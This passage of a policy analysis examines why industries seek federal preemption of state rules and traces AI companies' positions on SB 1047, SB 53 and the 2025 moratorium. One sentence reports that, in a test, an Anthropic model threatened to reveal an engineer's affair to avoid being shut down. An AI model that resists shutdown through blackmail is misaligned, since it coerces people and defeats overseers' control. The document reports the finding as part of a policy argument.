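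*Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2007), a study of climate policy, combines two theories of why groups ask for federal rules. The older one explains why environmentalists and state officials ask Congress for a national minimum, or floor: states might weaken their rules to attract business, or suffer from pollution that drifts in from their neighbors. The other, which the paper calls "defensive preemption," explains why industry asks for federal ceilings once some states have passed strict laws.

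State laws on climate change led both industry and environmentalists to go to Congress. The laws alarmed industry but did not satisfy environmentalists, since a few states acting alone could not do much about a global problem. DeShazo and Freeman called this the "regulatory sweet spot". They added that state activity helps explain when Congress acts but not what kind of law it writes, which depends more on the problem, the available policy tools and the aims of the strongest interest groups.

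In the model, a company facing no state laws pays nothing, so any federal rule would cost it money. Once it faces three state laws, the same company gains from a federal ceiling. It can therefore oppose federal regulation one year and ask for it a few years later without changing its aims. This makes a change of position weak evidence that a company has come to believe in regulation, or that it never did.

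Smaller industries have followed the same path. In 1976, California became the first state to set energy standards for refrigerators, freezers and air conditioners, and by 1986 six states had standards for at least one product. Manufacturers then negotiated a compromise with energy efficiency advocates, which Congress passed in 1987, setting national standards and blocking most state ones. Klass (2010) found that these preemption rules still severely limited what states could require of appliances, and proposed changes that would allow state innovation without creating a "fifty-state patchwork".

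Mattress makers sought a national fire standard from an agency instead of Congress. Their trade association asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission for one after other states began to consider following California's standard, according to an article on the website of Hollingsworth LLP (2020), a law firm. The commission proposed a standard generally similar to California's. In the model's terms, the manufacturers were asking for a ceiling about as strict as the rule they already had to meet, which would save them only the cost of future differences between state rules.

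Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, argues that older, heavily developed states, rather than industry, were the main force behind federal environmental law. In his account, these states were already moving toward regulation, and they gained a competitive advantage over less developed states by getting Congress to impose minimum air standards on them. This theory and the industry theory can both be partly right, because Johnston's explains minimum standards better than it explains bans on stricter state standards, which would have done little for a state that wanted its neighbors to tighten up.

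Hills (2007) argued in *Against Preemption* that judges should refuse to infer preemption from vague statutes. Companies that want a uniform rule would then have to ask Congress for one openly, and their opponents could argue back. Because business groups are good at getting Congress's attention, a problem that began in a few states would be more likely to get a national debate.

### How one state's rule spreads without Congress

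The model assumes that a company builds one product to the strictest state's standard. The political scientist David Vogel named this kind of upward pressure on standards the "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. The opposite is the "Delaware effect", in which states compete for company registrations by offering rules that managers like.

*Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) describes how strict product standards spread between countries. When a large, rich market adopts one, foreign companies that want to sell there redesign their products. They then want their own government to adopt the same standard, so that they can make one version for everybody and their domestic competitors have to redesign too. They often ally with environmental groups, an arrangement scholars call "Baptists and bootleggers", after the two groups that had reason to support bans on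 selling alcohol.

Money already spent on compliance strengthens the effect. Before it complies, the company that faces state laws at 2, 3 and 4 would save $24 million from a federal ceiling at 2. If half of what it pays for strictness is a one-time engineering cost, its remaining costs after it complies are $20 million for strictness and $4 million for the extra laws. Under a ceiling at 2 it would pay $10 million, so the saving drops to $14 million. A ceiling at 4 still saves $4 million. Complying therefore reduces the company's reason to fight for a weak federal rule but not its reason to want a uniform one. This is one way a company can oppose a state bill, comply with the law, and then sincerely recommend it to Congress.

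Vogel and Kagan listed four conditions that make the effect more likely:

- The rule concerns a product rather than the way a company makes it. A country can turn away a car with a dirty engine, but steel from a dirty furnace looks the same as any other steel.
- The strict market is large compared with the lax one.
- Compliance costs less than losing access to the strict market.
- The standards in a company's main export market are much stricter than those at home.

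Two trade disputes show how much the cost of compliance matters. When the European Community banned fur from animals caught in leg-hold traps, Canada and, to a lesser extent, the United States tightened their own rules, a fairly cheap change. When the Community banned beef from cattle treated with hormones, the United States gave up the export market instead of changing how its cattle were raised.

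Large statistical studies have mixed results. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found evidence consistent with the theory for car emission standards in developing countries that export to stricter ones. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, studied the cost of US states' pollution rules from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". These results are compatible, because the first study covers standards for a product, while much of the pollution-control spending in the second is on factories.

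State laws on frontier AI fall somewhere between product and process rules. Testing a model and publishing a safety framework are part of how a developer works, as furnace controls are for a steelmaker. But a developer that moves its computers to another state must still comply if it offers the model in the strict one. A framework posted online for Californians is also available to everyone. The California effect should therefore be strong for disclosure rules. It may be weaker for rules about how people use a chatbot, because a company can change the settings by location.

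### Carmakers and the emission laws of 1965 and 1967

California began regulating vehicle emissions in the late 1950s. Carmakers at the time opposed any program that might raise costs and reduce sales, and called for more research, according to a reference article from EBSCO. The model would predict this, because with only one state acting, a federal law would have cost the companies money without removing many differences between state rules.

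In 1965 Congress let the federal government set emission standards for new cars. The industry's role in this is less clear than its role in what followed. According to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), the case for uniform standards rested mainly on testimony from James Quigley, a federal health department official. Quigley told senators to imagine being a manufacturer facing a different rule in each state: "You would go out of your mind". But Congress didn't expressly block state standards, and several states soon adopted their own.

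By 1967, carmakers were "adamant" about needing a single national emission standard, according to a Senate committee cited in the D.C. Circuit's *Motor and Equipment Manufacturers Association, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1979). AI developers would recognize the House committee's reason, which was that manufacturers make design decisions far in advance and need clear and consistent answers about the rules. Congress then barred states from setting emission standards for new cars.

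California's representatives won an exception. The federal government could waive preemption for any state that had adopted emission standards before March 30, 1966, and only California had done so. Carmakers therefore faced two standards instead of one. The Senate committee considered this tolerable because there was "only one potential variation".

In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards, but only if they copied them exactly and gave manufacturers at least two years' notice. In 1990 it also barred those states from forcing companies to build a "third vehicle", a car that met neither the federal nor the Californian standard. These rules limited the number of different laws, however many states took part. Suppose the federal standard has strictness 3, California's has strictness 4, and ten more states want to go beyond the federal one. If all ten copy California, the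 company in the model pays $42 million. If each writes its own law at strictness 4 or below, the company pays $62 million, though its strictest product is no stricter.

Manufacturers still disputed some differences between state and federal rules even when the standards were identical. In the 1979 case, they challenged California's limit on how much maintenance they could require of car owners. They argued that the state's exception to the ban on state rules did not cover maintenance rules for cars already on the road. The D.C. Circuit ruled against them, holding that the exception was as broad as the ban.

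A company that asks for an exclusive federal rule can't be sure that it will stay as weak as it was when Congress passed it, as the carmakers also learned. In 1970 Congress ordered a 90% cut in hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by 1975, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976, as OpenJurist's *Ford Motor Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* recounts. Congress left preemption in place. The industry had lobbied hard against the bill, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Emissions Standards Act (1965)*. Congress and regulators later postponed the deadlines several times.

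A federal ceiling on state rules can also become stricter. Carlson, a law professor, writes that at the Trump administration's urging, Congress has overturned three of the waivers that let California go beyond the federal rules. Carmakers that had planned around California's standards then had to redo their plans. The stability the industry asked for in 1967 depended on Congress keeping the compromise that allowed those waivers.

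### Chemical makers and the reform of 2016

Chemical makers wanted federal preemption partly because federal regulation was so weak that states passed their own laws. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was supposed to cover new and existing chemicals, but Karakitsos (2026) told a House committee that it "failed to regulate existing chemicals" in any meaningful way, partly because of a 1991 court decision.

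Chemical companies complained about more than compliance costs. The American Chemistry Council's *2016 Amendments to TSCA* describes how public confidence in the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) declined and buyers came under pressure to drop certain products. The council, the industry's trade association, calls that pressure unscientific, but even by its account the industry lost sales because customers didn't trust the regulator. The cost model leaves out this kind of trust. The need for it could lead a company to prefer a real federal rule to a moratorium, since a moratorium does nothing to convince a nervous customer that a product is safe.

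Preemption had sunk earlier attempts at reform. The compromise that finally passed in 2016, the Lautenberg Act, was much narrower than a general ban on state chemical laws, as K&L Gates' *The “Most Contentious Issue”* (2016), a law firm's note to clients, explains:

- States lose the power to restrict a chemical only when the EPA finds that it poses no unreasonable risk or issues a rule to deal with the risk. The loss covers only the uses and hazards that the EPA examined.
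- While the EPA studies a high-priority chemical, states generally can't add new restrictions on it. This "pause preemption" is in effect a short moratorium on one chemical at a time.
- State restrictions from before April 22, 2016, remain in force, and so do later actions under state laws that existed in August 2003. That date protects Proposition 65, California's law requiring warnings about harmful chemicals.
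- States may copy federal rules and enforce them separately, and may keep their disclosure laws. They can also apply for waivers.

The first ten chemicals that the EPA studied were exempt from the pause, and the bill's supporters emphasized such concessions in the Senate debate (Congressional Record (2016)). The House passed the bill 403 to 12.

Older state restrictions survived, so chemical companies mostly gained protection from future ones. In the cost model, a company facing state laws at 2, 3 and 4 would still pay $44 million, but removing the 50% chance of a fourth state law at 6 would save it an expected $11 million. That is nearly three times the $4 million it would save if an equally strict federal law replaced the existing state laws. A federal law that leaves existing state laws in place can therefore still benefit an industry that worries mainly about new ones.

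The industry is no longer satisfied with the settlement. *The Foundation Is Set*, which the American Chemistry Council published a decade after the reform, urges Congress to change the law again.

### Food companies and the labeling law of 2016

In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on food made with genetically modified ingredients, to take effect in July 2016. Connecticut and Maine had passed similar laws that would start only if enough neighboring states joined them. Vermont had about 0.2% of the country's population, so by Vogel and Kagan's second condition it should have had little influence. But national food companies print packages in huge runs and ship them through shared warehouses, so making special packages for Vermont would have been a nuisance. Leaving the state would have been embarrassing. In March 2016 General Mills announced that it would label its products nationwide.

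Much of the industry first asked for something close to a moratorium. A bill that the House passed in July 2015 would have blocked state labeling laws and made federal labeling voluntary, but the Senate refused to advance a similar bill in March 2016. By then Campbell Soup had broken with its competitors and endorsed mandatory national labels. The law that Congress passed that July required disclosure but let companies use a code that shoppers scan with a phone, which was easier on them than Vermont's printed words. It also blocked state labeling laws at once. The Agriculture Department didn't finish its rules until December 2018 and companies had until 2022 to comply, so in practice they had a moratorium for several years.

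The date when preemption begins can matter as much as the strictness of the rule. If an AI bill displaced state laws as soon as it was signed but gave an agency three years to write the federal rules, companies would avoid three years of compliance costs, even if the final rules were strict.

### Technology companies and a privacy law that Congress didn't pass

California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in June 2018. That September, executives from companies including Google, Apple, Amazon and AT&T told a Senate committee that they would support a federal privacy law, and several wanted it to override state laws. Few large technology companies had shown much enthusiasm for a federal law before. The timing fits well with the idea that companies back federal rules to avoid state ones, but the EU's data protection law had also taken effect that May, and companies were already spending money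 to comply with it.

Companies that wanted a federal privacy law did not get one. A House committee approved a privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it. California Democrats objected that the bill would replace their state's protections with weaker ones. Another attempt failed in 2024 after further arguments over preemption of state laws.

Companies adapted in two ways. Microsoft said in 2019 that it would extend the main rights in California's law to customers across the United States, a clear example of the California effect. Industry groups also promoted state laws modeled on Virginia's 2021 law, which was friendlier to business than California's, and many states adopted similar ones. In the model, similar state laws are the second-best result for a company that can't get a federal ceiling. They save it most of the $2 million per law, and a company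 that can steer states toward a mild template also faces less strict rules. California kept its stricter law, though, so a company offering a single service nationwide still had to meet it or treat Californians differently.

### Climate change and insurance

The climate case that inspired DeShazo and Freeman fits their theory poorly. In 2007 they expected Congress to soon pass a climate law with a cap-and-trade system, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits to pollute. States were acting, industry wanted uniformity, and environmentalists wanted more than the states could deliver. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Johnston attributes the failure to most states expecting to lose from such a law in the short and medium term. The theory accounted for what interest groups wanted but not for senators, who answer to their states.

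Insurance fits the theory even less well, because insurers were divided over federal regulation. American insurers have long dealt with a separate regulator in every state, so the theory predicts that they would want federal regulation more than almost any other industry. In 2006 two senators proposed letting life and property insurers choose a federal regulator. Under the cost model, this option can't hurt a company, since it would take the option only if it was cheaper. Yet major interests within the industry joined state commissioners in opposing the bill, according to Insurance Journal's *States balk at growing trend of federal preemption* (2006).

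Competition, which the model leaves out, is a likely explanation for why some insurers prefer state regulation. An insurer that operates in one state pays nothing for differences between state laws, so it would gain nothing from a uniform rule, while its national rivals would save money and could lower their prices. Companies also spend decades getting to know their existing regulators, and a new federal office would make some of that knowledge worthless. AI developers have fewer reasons of this kind to prefer state regulation, because they sell nationally almost from the day they launch. When one of them supports a state law anyway, the cost of complying with different state laws can't explain its support.

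## What did AI companies ask for in 2023 and 2024, before Congress tried to block state laws?

In the spring of 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for a strict federal rule on frontier models, though no state had a law on them. The cost model in the previous section doesn't explain his request, because under that model a company has no reason to want a federal rule when there are no differing state laws to avoid. Fifteen months later, California's legislature was close to passing a bill on frontier models, and OpenAI opposed it.

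### The Senate hearing of May 2023

Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist and a critic of the AI industry.

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman proposed:

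- a new agency that would license the development of AI above a set level of ability, and could revoke a license
- safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself onto other computers
- audits by independent experts

Senator Lindsey Graham compared this with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power plants, and asked whether the threat of losing a license would make companies behave. Altman agreed that an agency should be able to revoke licenses.

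Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and not for the models of 2023. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where to draw the line, Altman said the easiest measure was the computing power used to train a model. He would have preferred to define dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents, but thought this would be harder. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, researchers and open-source developers, and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

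Five weeks later, Altman answered the senators' follow-up questions in writing, more cautiously. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. He wrote that licensees "could be required" to assess risks before release, and that nobody had yet settled how to define these models or protect smaller firms. He did not repeat his call for a new agency.

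IBM's Montgomery, by contrast, used her opening statement to ask for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*, a record of the hearing published by Tech Policy Press). Under her proposal, Congress would define the high-risk uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and assess the effects of high-risk systems before using them.

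Montgomery gave answers that could support either side of the debate over a new agency. When Graham asked whether the country needed one, she said "I don't think so," because existing regulators could handle most of the issues. On licenses she said "some of them, potentially, yes". Senator Cory Booker later asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized agency, and she replied "Oh, absolutely". Pressed further, she said only that Congress needed the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI.

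Neither company asked Congress to override state laws. Marcus, rather than either company, warned that Missouri and California might adopt different rules and force companies to train separate models. Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned federal preemption, but she was talking about online privacy.

Some senators doubted the idea. Hendrix reports that Josh Hawley said companies usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them, and suggested that Congress let people sue AI developers instead. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, complained of industries that tell Congress they favor rules, "but not those rules", though he said he sensed that these witnesses were genuinely willing to take part.

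### Microsoft's blueprint and the White House commitments

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), published nine days after the hearing, combined IBM's approach with OpenAI's. It divided AI into three layers and proposed different rules for each:

- For applications, the products that people use, courts and agencies would mostly enforce existing law.
- For highly capable models, a new government agency would issue licenses.
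- For infrastructure, the agency would place duties on the operators of the data centers where companies train and run those models.

Microsoft also proposed a special rule for AI that controls electrical grids, water systems or city traffic. Such systems would need "safety brakes" that let people stop them, and could run only in licensed data centers. Microsoft, one of the largest operators of data centers, would need these licenses itself, and smaller cloud companies might struggle to get them. Its president, Brad Smith, cited the blueprint again when he testified to the Judiciary Committee that September (Smith (2023)). By then Blumenthal and Hawley had published an outline for a law with an independent licensing body.

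In June 2023, Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred a "hub-and-spoke" system to a "Department of AI". Under that system, the agencies that already regulate each industry would oversee AI, with advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks, protect their model weights from theft, and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The promises covered only models more powerful than those already available, and companies could not be fined for breaking them. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues took effect.

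The table codes these statements using the scheme from the second section. A strictness of 1 means publishing or reporting, and 3 means a government can block a release.

| Statement | Forum | Strictness | Condition for displacing state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | New federal agency | 3 | Not stated |
| Altman's written answers, June 2023 | Congress | 3 | Not stated |
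| IBM's testimony, May 2023 | Congress and existing agencies | 1 | Not stated |
| Microsoft's blueprint, May 2023 | New government agency | 3 | Not stated |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Not stated | 0 | Not stated |

IBM's score is the most debatable, since a coder who gave weight to Montgomery's word "potentially" might choose 3. The commitments score 0 because they created no legal duty, but a law with the same content would score 2 because it would require outside testing. Altman also wanted standards with global effect, which the table leaves out.

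The last column is the same in every row. There were no state laws on frontier models for a federal rule to displace, so these statements can't show whether a company wanted the federal rule to be the only one.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computational operations. No model released by that summer was publicly known to have passed the computation threshold, so the bill was aimed mainly at future models, like the licenses Altman had proposed.

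In its final form the bill would have required the developer of such a model to:

- write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol, a plan for preventing "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage
- keep the ability to shut down the copies of the model that it controlled
- take "reasonable care" to avoid causing critical harms
- pay for regular outside audits, though it could ignore the auditor's recommendations
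- send the attorney general a statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours

The California bill also protected whistleblowers and required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* also lists the developer's main duties and reports that companies could face civil penalties for ignoring them.

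Much of the dispute over SB 1047 was about liability. People can already sue a company whose carelessness injures them, but it was unclear how much care an AI developer owed to the victims of somebody else's misuse. In a letter to an Assembly committee, Anthropic (2024) compared AI developers with laptop manufacturers. Courts don't blame a manufacturer when a terrorist uses its laptop to plan an attack, because the company could not realistically have prevented it. But a developer can train an AI system to refuse, so Anthropic argued that developers should have to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps to prevent it. The bill would have let courts consider a developer's safety protocol when deciding whether it had been careful enough.

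Earlier versions of the bill gave the state more power. One would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual certifications, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that legislators later placed the division under a board, let it update the definition of a covered model from 2027, and added the outside audits.

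### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic told the committee on July 23 that it did not support the bill as written, but would if legislators accepted all its amendments. It objected most to what it called pre-harm enforcement, under which the state could sue a company over an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. Its own leaders had spent months writing a safety policy, and the first product launch under that policy had exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic proposed that companies write their own plans, that the state punish them for lying about the plans, and that courts hold them responsible if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe.

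The Assembly Appropriations Committee amended the bill in mid-August. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original" in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21 (Anthropic (2024)).

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the amended bill did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but moved some of its powers to another state agency, which could set binding requirements for auditors |
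| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing plans, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Narrowed it, but let the attorney general seek court orders to enforce any part of the bill |
| Make the quality of a safety plan a factor in liability | Did so |
| Remove the customer checks by cloud companies | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report an incident | Kept 72 hours |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Left them broad |

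The 15 days that Anthropic wanted later became the normal deadline in the draft Great American AI Act.

Amodei wrote to Newsom that SB 1047's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that he was not certain. He valued the bill's requirement that companies be honest about their safety plans, because some companies still had no plan, others had vague ones, and nothing stopped them from misleading the public. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, and his letter was weaker than the endorsement people often attribute to Anthropic.

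### OpenAI's letter and the other objections

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on the same day as Amodei's letter. The company also emailed a copy to the press, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Kwon supported the bill's aim of safe development, but wrote that regulation of frontier models must be "shaped and implemented at the federal level" (OpenAI (2024)). He gave several reasons:

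- Chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and the expertise is in federal agencies.
- States would compete with Washington for the few people who understand these risks.
- The United States had already joined several international agreements on AI safety.
- One national policy would help American companies compete with China.
- The bill could drive companies and engineers out of California.

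He left some subjects to the states, including bias in hiring, deepfakes, and the building of data centers and power plants. State laws on these subjects would mostly not affect how OpenAI trains and tests its models.

For his last reason, Kwon relied on Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren had told Wiener that she rarely gave the state legislature her views on its bills. Kwon quoted her warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California. The bill applied wherever a developer was based, so only stopping releases in California would have helped companies avoid it. Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress also wrote to Newsom opposing the bill.

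Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized any particular provision. He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but doubted that it would.

Google and Meta had also sent Wiener letters raising concerns. Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavorable for developing and deploying AI, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Meta also worried about open weights. The bill did not require developers to shut down copies of a model they didn't control, but they might still share liability for how someone used one.

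Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) criticized the bill on behalf of start-ups. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote that the thresholds were arbitrary and would shift. He also wrote that more start-ups would pass the $100 million threshold as training became more expensive. The firm argued that the law should punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating how developers build models.

Elon Musk surprised many people by posting on X on August 26, 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047, though he called it a tough call. He said he had favored AI regulation for over 20 years. In September 2023, after a private meeting between senators and technology executives, he had told reporters that AI needed a federal "referee", so he evidently saw no conflict between a national regulator and a state law.

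| Company or person | Main objection | View on forum | Position on the amended bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | State bodies would enforce rules on national security matters | Federal for frontier models, with states handling other subjects | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Penalties before any harm, and vague agency powers | Federal in theory, but Congress is too slow | Benefits "likely" exceed costs |
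| Google | Concerns in a letter to Wiener | In 2023, preferred existing federal agencies | Critical |
| Meta | Effects on development in California and on open models | Not the center of its case | Critical |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Thresholds that could catch start-ups, and rules on models instead of uses | Not the center of its case | Opposed |
| Musk | None serious enough to oppose it | Wanted a federal "referee" in 2023 | Supported |

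### Newsom's veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and so would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. IBM had made a similar argument to the Senate.

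Newsom and Andreessen Horowitz both disliked the threshold, Newsom because he feared it would miss too many small models and Andreessen Horowitz because it feared the threshold would cover too many small companies.

Newsom rejected OpenAI's central argument. He disagreed with those who said California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He then asked academics and other experts to advise him on what a state law should contain. Their report influenced SB 53, which he signed a year later.

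### Did the companies object to the forum or the content?

If a company objects only to states making the rules, it should still oppose a state bill after its content changes, but be willing to accept similar duties from Congress. If it objects only to the content, amending the state bill should change its position.

Anthropic mostly fits the second description. Its July letter asked for less state power, but it proposed a different California law rather than a federal one. The main exception was military and intelligence uses of AI, which it thought the federal government should debate. After legislators accepted about half of what it wanted, it moved from not supporting the California bill to cautiously favoring it.

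Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also objected mainly to what the bill required. An identical federal law would have imposed the same liability on developers of open models and applied the same $100 million threshold to start-ups.

Of the companies that wrote to California, only OpenAI had earlier asked the Senate for licensing, so it is the best test case. Its letter passes the first half of the forum test. Kwon wrote it six days after the committee amended the bill but didn't discuss the amendments. He objected to California being the enforcer, so only an amendment that removed frontier safety from the bill could have satisfied him.

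The bill was also no stricter than what Altman had asked for. It required outside audits, which score 2, and let the attorney general ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred, which brings it close to 3. But developers did not need the state's permission to release a model, which a licensing system would have required. Altman had also written that developers, the companies building on their models, and users should share responsibility for harm. So it would have been hard for OpenAI to call the bill's content excessive without contradicting its chief executive.

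OpenAI does less well on the second half of the test. Kwon endorsed three bills in Congress. One would have established in law the US AI Safety Institute, the federal testing office later renamed CAISI, and the other two would have funded research resources and education. None would have put safety duties on developers. Kwon did not mention licensing, a new agency or the outline by Blumenthal and Hawley. He did praise President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report safety tests of their largest models, so OpenAI scores 1. OpenAI had earlier asked for the strictest kind of federal rule and was now praising much weaker ones.

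Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, accused Altman of calling for regulation and then opposing it once it was a real possibility. OpenAI said they had misrepresented its position. Kwon was writing about a state bill and did not have to list everything the company wanted from Congress. Since the hearing, developers had also gained a federal body to work with, the Safety Institute. But Anthropic could work with the institute too, and both companies signed testing agreements with it later that August.

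Judging by its letter, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 because it was a state bill. The letter doesn't show that OpenAI wanted the same rules from the federal government. OpenAI took little risk in asking for a licensing law in 2023, because Congress had no such bill ready to pass. If California had accepted Kwon's argument in 2024 that regulation of frontier models should be left to the federal government, OpenAI would have faced no binding safety rules for those models beyond Biden's reporting requirement, which any later president could revoke and Trump revoked in January 2025.

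Amodei also thought that the federal government might "in theory" be the best regulator for these risks, but he expected Congress to act too late. He suggested that California use the Safety Institute's guidance to make up for its lack of national security expertise, which partly answers Kwon's first point. He and Kwon disagreed largely about what a state should do while Congress does nothing. Anthropic also cited federal delay when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, writing that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington" (Anthropic (2025)).

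## What did companies say when Washington tried to override state AI laws?

Soon after Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, his administration asked companies and the public what to put in a national AI Action Plan. In comments sent that March, several developers asked Washington outright to override state laws.

### The comments of March 2025

OpenAI proposed relief from state AI bills for developers that volunteered to give the federal government access to their models and share what they learned about national security risks. It had counted 781 such bills so far that year. The Commerce Department would run the program, perhaps through a reworked version of the AI Safety Institute, which already tested models.

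The offer would have cost OpenAI little, because it had signed a voluntary testing agreement with that institute the previous August. The offer scores 0 for strictness, since any company could decline to take part. It would have needed an act of Congress, because a voluntary program can't override state law by itself. A developer that joined would have had costs close to the lowest in the cost model, where Congress blocks state laws and adds no federal rule.

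Google asked the administration to support a federal law overriding state laws on frontier models, which it considered a federal matter. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the federal government to set any rules on building models and the states to only punish harmful uses. It had made a similar argument against SB 1047.

Meta and Microsoft focused more on other subjects. Meta's most prominent requests were that the government support open models and declare that training on public data is fair use under copyright law. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke mainly about electricity, skilled workers and exports when he testified to the Senate in May.

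Anthropic did not ask for preemption. It wanted federal agencies to test models for national security risks, and it wanted tighter controls on chip exports. It also predicted that very powerful AI could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027, which gave it a reason to dislike a plan that would stop states from acting for ten years.

### The ten-year moratorium

The House passed the bill containing the moratorium 215 to 214. Senators were using a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster but allows only provisions with a real effect on spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the provision so that states would have to stop enforcing AI laws to get a share of some new broadband money.

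Two weeks before the House vote, Altman told Cruz's committee that he could hardly imagine how OpenAI would comply with 50 different sets of rules, and he asked for one light-touch federal framework. He also said that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Two years earlier, he had asked senators to require licensing.

Dario Amodei made Anthropic's case against the moratorium in a New York Times opinion article on June 5. He called it "far too blunt an instrument". His argument ran roughly as follows:

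- AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, so nobody can know which rules will make sense in ten.
- Tests had already found worrying behavior. In one, Anthropic's own model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down.
- Congress had no federal plan ready, so blocking the states would leave nobody able to act.
- Congress should instead require frontier developers to publish how they test for serious risks and what they do about them. That federal standard could then replace state laws.

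Amodei's opposition was conditional. He would have accepted preemption in exchange for a transparency law, which scores 1 on the strictness scale.

Supporters replied that Congress needed time to write a national law, and that without a moratorium, state laws would pile up in the meantime. Cruz compared the moratorium to a 1998 law that temporarily barred new taxes on internet access. But if DeShazo and Freeman are right that state activity helps push Congress to act, a moratorium would reduce the pressure to write the federal law that was supposed to follow.

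| Company | Position on the moratorium | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Backed it | Marc Andreessen, its co-founder, supported it publicly |
| Google and Meta | Backed it through lobbyists | Financial Times report, June 2025 |
| Microsoft | Backed it through lobbyists | The same report, although Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, said that banning regulation would hold the field back |
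| OpenAI | Leaned toward it | Altman's testimony about 50 sets of rules |
| Anthropic | Opposed it | Amodei's article |
| xAI | Took no clear side | Musk attacked the whole bill, mainly over its cost |

The evidence is weakest for Google, Meta and Microsoft, because lobbyists often act for several clients at once and the companies said less in public. OpenAI's position is also unclear, because Altman wanted a federal framework to replace state laws, and the moratorium would have blocked state laws without creating one.

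The moratorium failed because of Republicans. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions, then withdrew her support and led the effort to remove the provision. Cruz himself voted to remove it after the deal collapsed, so the 99 to 1 vote exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption itself.

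Three weeks later, the finished AI Action Plan told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. By November, Republicans in Congress were trying again, promoting new language to block enforcement of state AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

In a letter opposing both the new language and a planned executive order, Rep. Doris Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, pointed out that Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, OpenAI was "pleased" with it, and Meta had also spoken well of it. This was a good debating point, but OpenAI had praised SB 53 as a path toward "harmonization with the federal government". A company can welcome a state law because it hopes Congress will adopt similar rules nationally and bar states from setting their own.

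### The executive order and the March 2026 framework

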